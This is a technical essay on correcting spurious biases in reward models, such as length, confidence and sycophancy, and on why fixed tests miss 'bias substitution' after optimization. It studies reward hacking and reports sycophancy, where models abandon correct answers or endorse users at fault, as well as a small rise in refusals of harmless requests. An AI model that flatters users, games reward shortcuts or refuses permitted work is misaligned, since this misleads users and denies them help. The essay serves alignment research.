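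Real cases are less extreme, and accuracy on fixed pairs is still somewhat informative. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and used another of those models to measure the quality of the resulting answers. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this quality when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 after PPO. But the experiment varied the amount of noise, not which shortcut a model had learned, so accuracy may be a poorer guide to whether a correction has worked.

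### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues compare two language models, one optimized against the original reward and one against the corrected reward. They classify the correction by the change in true reward and by whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one has changed on average:

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
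|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In the factual-question example, removing the length bonus led to harmful substitution, because confidence rose and answers got worse.

Overcorrection can occur because the correction is too strong or because it removed useful information. To tell these causes apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only a fraction c of the correction and repeating the optimization for several values of c between 0 and 1. If some value improves the true reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the developer should not have targeted the feature in this way. A partial correction is often right for a partly valid feature. For example, if a reward model gives length a bonus of 1.0 where 0.4 would be right, removing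 60 percent of the bonus would be ideal, while removing all of it may do harm.

### The limits of a fixed test

Lamparth and colleagues' central theorem is that no score computed on a fixed distribution of responses can reliably distinguish between success, success with side effects, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the original reward, the corrected reward, the features and the true reward of every response. They construct four cases, one for each outcome, in which all such scores are identical. The cases differ only in the language model that training starts from.

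The proof needs only three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. The original reward is their sum, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction deletes length. In the audit responses, the features are unrelated to one another. In the starting model's answers, they may be correlated. If the features follow a normal distribution with unit variance, deleting length changes the average of each other feature by minus its correlation with length, divided by β. At β = 1 this gives:

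| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

A negative correlation between length and confidence is plausible because hedging adds words. If so, rewarding length also keeps confidence low, and removing the length reward lets confidence rise. The published proof uses a positive correlation, so confidence falls along with length. Lamparth and colleagues' definition counts either change in confidence as a side effect, although most developers would welcome a decline in both spurious features.

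The theorem depends on the audit responses coming from a different source than the starting model. If the starting model wrote the responses and β is known, a developer can weight each response by exp(r/β) to estimate what optimization would produce. This estimate becomes unreliable when optimization is strong. At β = 0.1, a response with a reward 1.0 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so a few responses determine the estimate.

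Another limitation of accuracy is that it depends only on how a reward model ranks responses. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on the language model as halving β. Reweighting methods can change the size of the margins, so a corrected reward model may seem safer only because its margins are smaller and it moves the language model less. A fair comparison should therefore use language models that have moved equally far from their starting point.

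A second theorem shows that measuring the true reward and every listed spurious feature on the answers of both optimized language models is a sufficient test. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. In practice, the test requires a trustworthy measure of quality for newly written answers and a complete list of spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that if the list is incomplete, the test can rule out substitution only among the measured features.

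### A length penalty in practice

To look for substitution in a real training run, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward came from an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus a penalty of λ for every 100 tokens. They trained four runs at each of three penalties, for 600 steps each, and tested the results on new prompts:

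| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
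| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The largest penalty made answers shorter, more confident and less accurate. Runs without a penalty stayed close to the starting model, so reinforcement learning in general did not cause the damage. MMLU accuracy did not fall, so a developer who tested only multiple-choice questions would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that the penalty discourages hedging, while earlier studies show that reward models favor confident answers. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model gives up a correct answer under pressure, did not clearly change.

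The experiment is strong evidence that a length penalty can do harm, but weaker evidence that removing a length bias does. Without the penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because it capped them at 256. The penalty of 4 was enough to bring length just below its starting value, and its other effects were too small to establish with four runs. Only the penalty of 8, which pushed answers well below their original length, did clear damage. Lamparth and colleagues did not match the penalty to the reward model's length preference, so the larger penalty may have created a preference for short answers.

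The experiment also did not directly test whether the reward model's bias toward confidence caused the 4-point rise in stated confidence or the 15-point fall in accuracy. The estimate for TriviaQA at the largest penalty is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 0.29 to 0.52. All runs used the same reward model, language model and set of training prompts.

Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict. Other users had judged all of these people to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the other answers, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic answers in some settings, although it did not clearly do so in the training experiment.

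### Re-tests of published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length on five reward models. Post-hoc calibration, from a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. The other is mechanistic reward shaping, applied here to length. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest.

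Across all answers to AlpacaEval prompts, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But when a reward model picks the best answer, it compares only answers to the same prompt. The table therefore gives the correlation within prompts and how often a judge preferred the corrected model's pick to the original model's. These win rates are adjusted for length, and 50 percent means no difference.

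| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Correlation, shaped | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older model) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (RewardBench 2 team) | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
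| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration nearly eliminated the overall correlation, but within prompts, three of the five reward models came to prefer shorter answers more strongly than they had preferred longer ones. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, calibration created or strengthened a preference for longer answers in all four of the newer models. One model's GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent, while the others changed by no more than 0.6 points. Reward shaping did better in four of the five AlpacaEval comparisons but did the most damage in the fifth.

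Most of these differences are small, and the comparison isn't neutral, because Lamparth and Fein also co-wrote the paper that introduced reward shaping. They used one calibration setting for all models, as the original implementation did. The re-test also doesn't demonstrate the limit the theorem describes. A fixed test with several answers to each prompt could have measured the correlation within prompts and exposed the problem without optimization. PRISM's penalty also pools responses to different prompts, so it needs the same check.

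### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reward or preference biases, and none reports enough to establish success by their standard. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the re-tests above. In one of the other three, Singhal and colleagues tried balancing their training data by length. Accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, close to chance. Simulated judges preferred the resulting language model to one trained with ordinary PPO in 57 percent of comparisons on Stack and 44 percent on RLCD.

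Another twelve works, including product-of-experts training, RRM and Crome, report better answers after optimization but do not track a stated list of other spurious features. Crome did measure refusals of harmless requests, which were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common than with the uncorrected reward model. An increase that small is probably acceptable, but a developer can judge that only after measuring it.

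The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on an optimized language model. DIR is one of them. Li and colleagues did test language models on mathematics, general knowledge and chat, but Lamparth and colleagues object that these results don't separate the effect of removing bias from general improvement.

A method marked "not established" may still have worked. Read strictly, the standard requires every other spurious feature to stay the same, which few useful corrections would achieve. The more practical criticism is that none of the surveyed works measured how confident the optimized model's answers sounded, even though a length correction could easily remove hedging.

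### Methods that name no feature

The theorem covers only corrections that target a single named feature, so it does not cover just-train-twice or environment inference. Lamparth and colleagues expect its conclusion to extend to methods that change the loss or the training data, but they do not prove this. The main step of the proof still applies to such methods, because it uses only the reward before and after the correction. If just-train-twice happened to change the same original reward into the same corrected reward, the same four starting models would produce the same changes in confidence and quality.

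The 1,000 pairs show how this could happen. Suppose the responses also differ in confidence:

| | Longer response wins | Shorter response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Longer response is more confident (420) | 300 | 120 |
| Shorter response is more confident (580) | 300 | 280 |

Standard training gives a length bonus of 0.49 and a confidence bonus of 0.42. An identification model that ranks by length alone gets the 400 pairs in the right-hand column wrong. Weighting these pairs by 1.64 reduces the length bonus to zero but leaves the confidence bonus at 0.42. On a fixed test, the shortcut would appear to have been cleanly removed.

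If the bonuses are rewards per standard deviation of each feature, and length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 in the starting model's answers, then optimizing against the original reward at β = 1 raises average confidence by 0.18 standard deviations. Optimizing against the corrected reward raises it by 0.42, or by 1.07 if λ is 6 instead of 1.64. All three reward models give the same reward for confidence, but the one with λ = 6 also rewards short answers, which tend to be confident.

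Image classifiers can show a more direct form of substitution, in which the corrected model itself relies more on another shortcut. According to Lamparth and colleagues, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that correcting for one labelled shortcut made classifiers rely more on an unlabelled one than standard training did. Reweighting preference pairs could have the same effect if a reward model cannot represent both features properly. In the example, a model that could use only confidence would raise its confidence bonus from 0.32 to 0.66 at λ = 6, because the more confident response wins 70 percent of the upweighted pairs but only half of the others.

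Label-free methods could also weaken several shortcuts at once, for instance when length and formatting mislead on the same pairs. There is little evidence either way, because few trials so far have both optimized a language model and tracked several features. Yang and colleagues came closer than most. They trained language models with PPO against their reward model, tested them on datasets other than the training ones, and checked for length and sycophancy, but these shortcuts were already well known. Wang and colleagues trained no language model on their patterned reward model, so it is unknown whether its failures on harmless questions would lead a language model to refuse more often.

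Monitoring is hardest when nobody has listed the features to track, which is also when label-free methods would be most useful. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for biases in the same reward model that the length-penalty experiment used. They changed one attribute of an answer at a time, keeping its length constant. For 10 of 17 candidate attributes, the reward model preferred the version that a strong language model judged to be worse. These 10 included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. A developer who monitored only length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed the triple spaces.

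Automated searches such as *UNMASK* and RewardExplainer could be more useful here if developers ran them on answers from before and after optimization to find features that have become more common. Developers also need independent quality ratings, since a fall in quality shows that something has gone wrong even if nobody can name the feature. The raters should not share the reward model's biases. For example, ratings from a language model that also favors confident answers could miss the change that a developer wants to detect.

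### A fair test for label-free methods

The most direct way to test a label-free method is to plant shortcuts in the training data and hide them from whoever applies the method. The experimenter then knows what the method should find. Moya and colleagues ran a similar test with hotel profiles and emojis, but their method used ties designed around the planted feature.

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted shortcuts in preference data for document questions, arithmetic and instruction-following. In one case, only the correct answers contained an irrelevant date. In another, all the correct answers to arithmetic problems were between 1 and 5. The planted pattern affected either 10 or 90 percent of the training data. They trained 162 Llama models in three sizes, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and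 a related method, KTO.

More contamination often lowered accuracy, but not always. Accuracy fell sharply when every chosen answer to a document question was "no answer", but on arithmetic it changed little and sometimes rose. A test of a remedy should therefore first confirm that the planted shortcut does harm under standard training.

Shuieh and colleagues tested no group-robustness method, and some of their data would not suit one, because it contains no conflicting pairs. A fair test needs such pairs in realistic proportions. It also needs tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic and code, so that the experimenter can measure the quality of new answers after optimization. Simulated annotators could then choose between responses according to quality plus known bonuses for features like these:

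| Planted feature | Relation to quality | Pairs in which it favors the chosen response | Success after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closing sentence that repeats the answer | None | 60% | No more common than after training on clean data |
| A written check of the calculation | Useful on prompts that ask for one | 65% | Common on those prompts only |
| Agreement with an answer the user suggests | Good only when the suggestion is correct | 60% | The model accepts correct suggestions and rejects wrong ones |

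One of these features is an irrelevant shortcut, one is partly valid, and the validity of the third, agreement, depends on whether the user is right. Agreement is probably also harder for a network to recognize than a closing sentence, so including it would test the assumption that the identification model learns the shortcut first. The features should be correlated with one another, so that correcting the reward model's reliance on one can shift the language model toward another. Some versions of the test should include random label errors, to show whether a method upweights useful exceptions to the shortcut or mislabeled examples.

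One team would plant the features, and another would apply the methods with access only to the prompts, responses and choices. Because just-train-twice is sensitive to its settings, the second team would fix a rule for choosing them in advance, such as average accuracy on held-out pairs. Standard training on the same pairs would show how much damage the shortcuts do, and standard training on clean pairs would show how much a method could recover. Group DRO, given the true group labels, would show how much of any failure comes from the missing labels.

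Both teams would then optimize language models against each reward model, starting from at least two models of different families. They would compare the results at equal distances from the starting model. They should track quality, the planted features, and some features that nobody planted, including length, confidence and refusals.

Testing five training methods with two sets of planted features and two starting models, repeated four times, would take 80 optimization runs. The length-penalty experiment took only 12, each of which fit on a single processor with a three-billion-parameter language model. Four repetitions may still be too few, because TriviaQA accuracy varied widely at the largest penalty.

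Planted features are probably easier to detect than natural ones such as a polished tone, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on ordinary preference data. Failure on planted features would be more informative, especially on the closing sentence, which adds nothing to a response's quality and is easy for a network to recognize.
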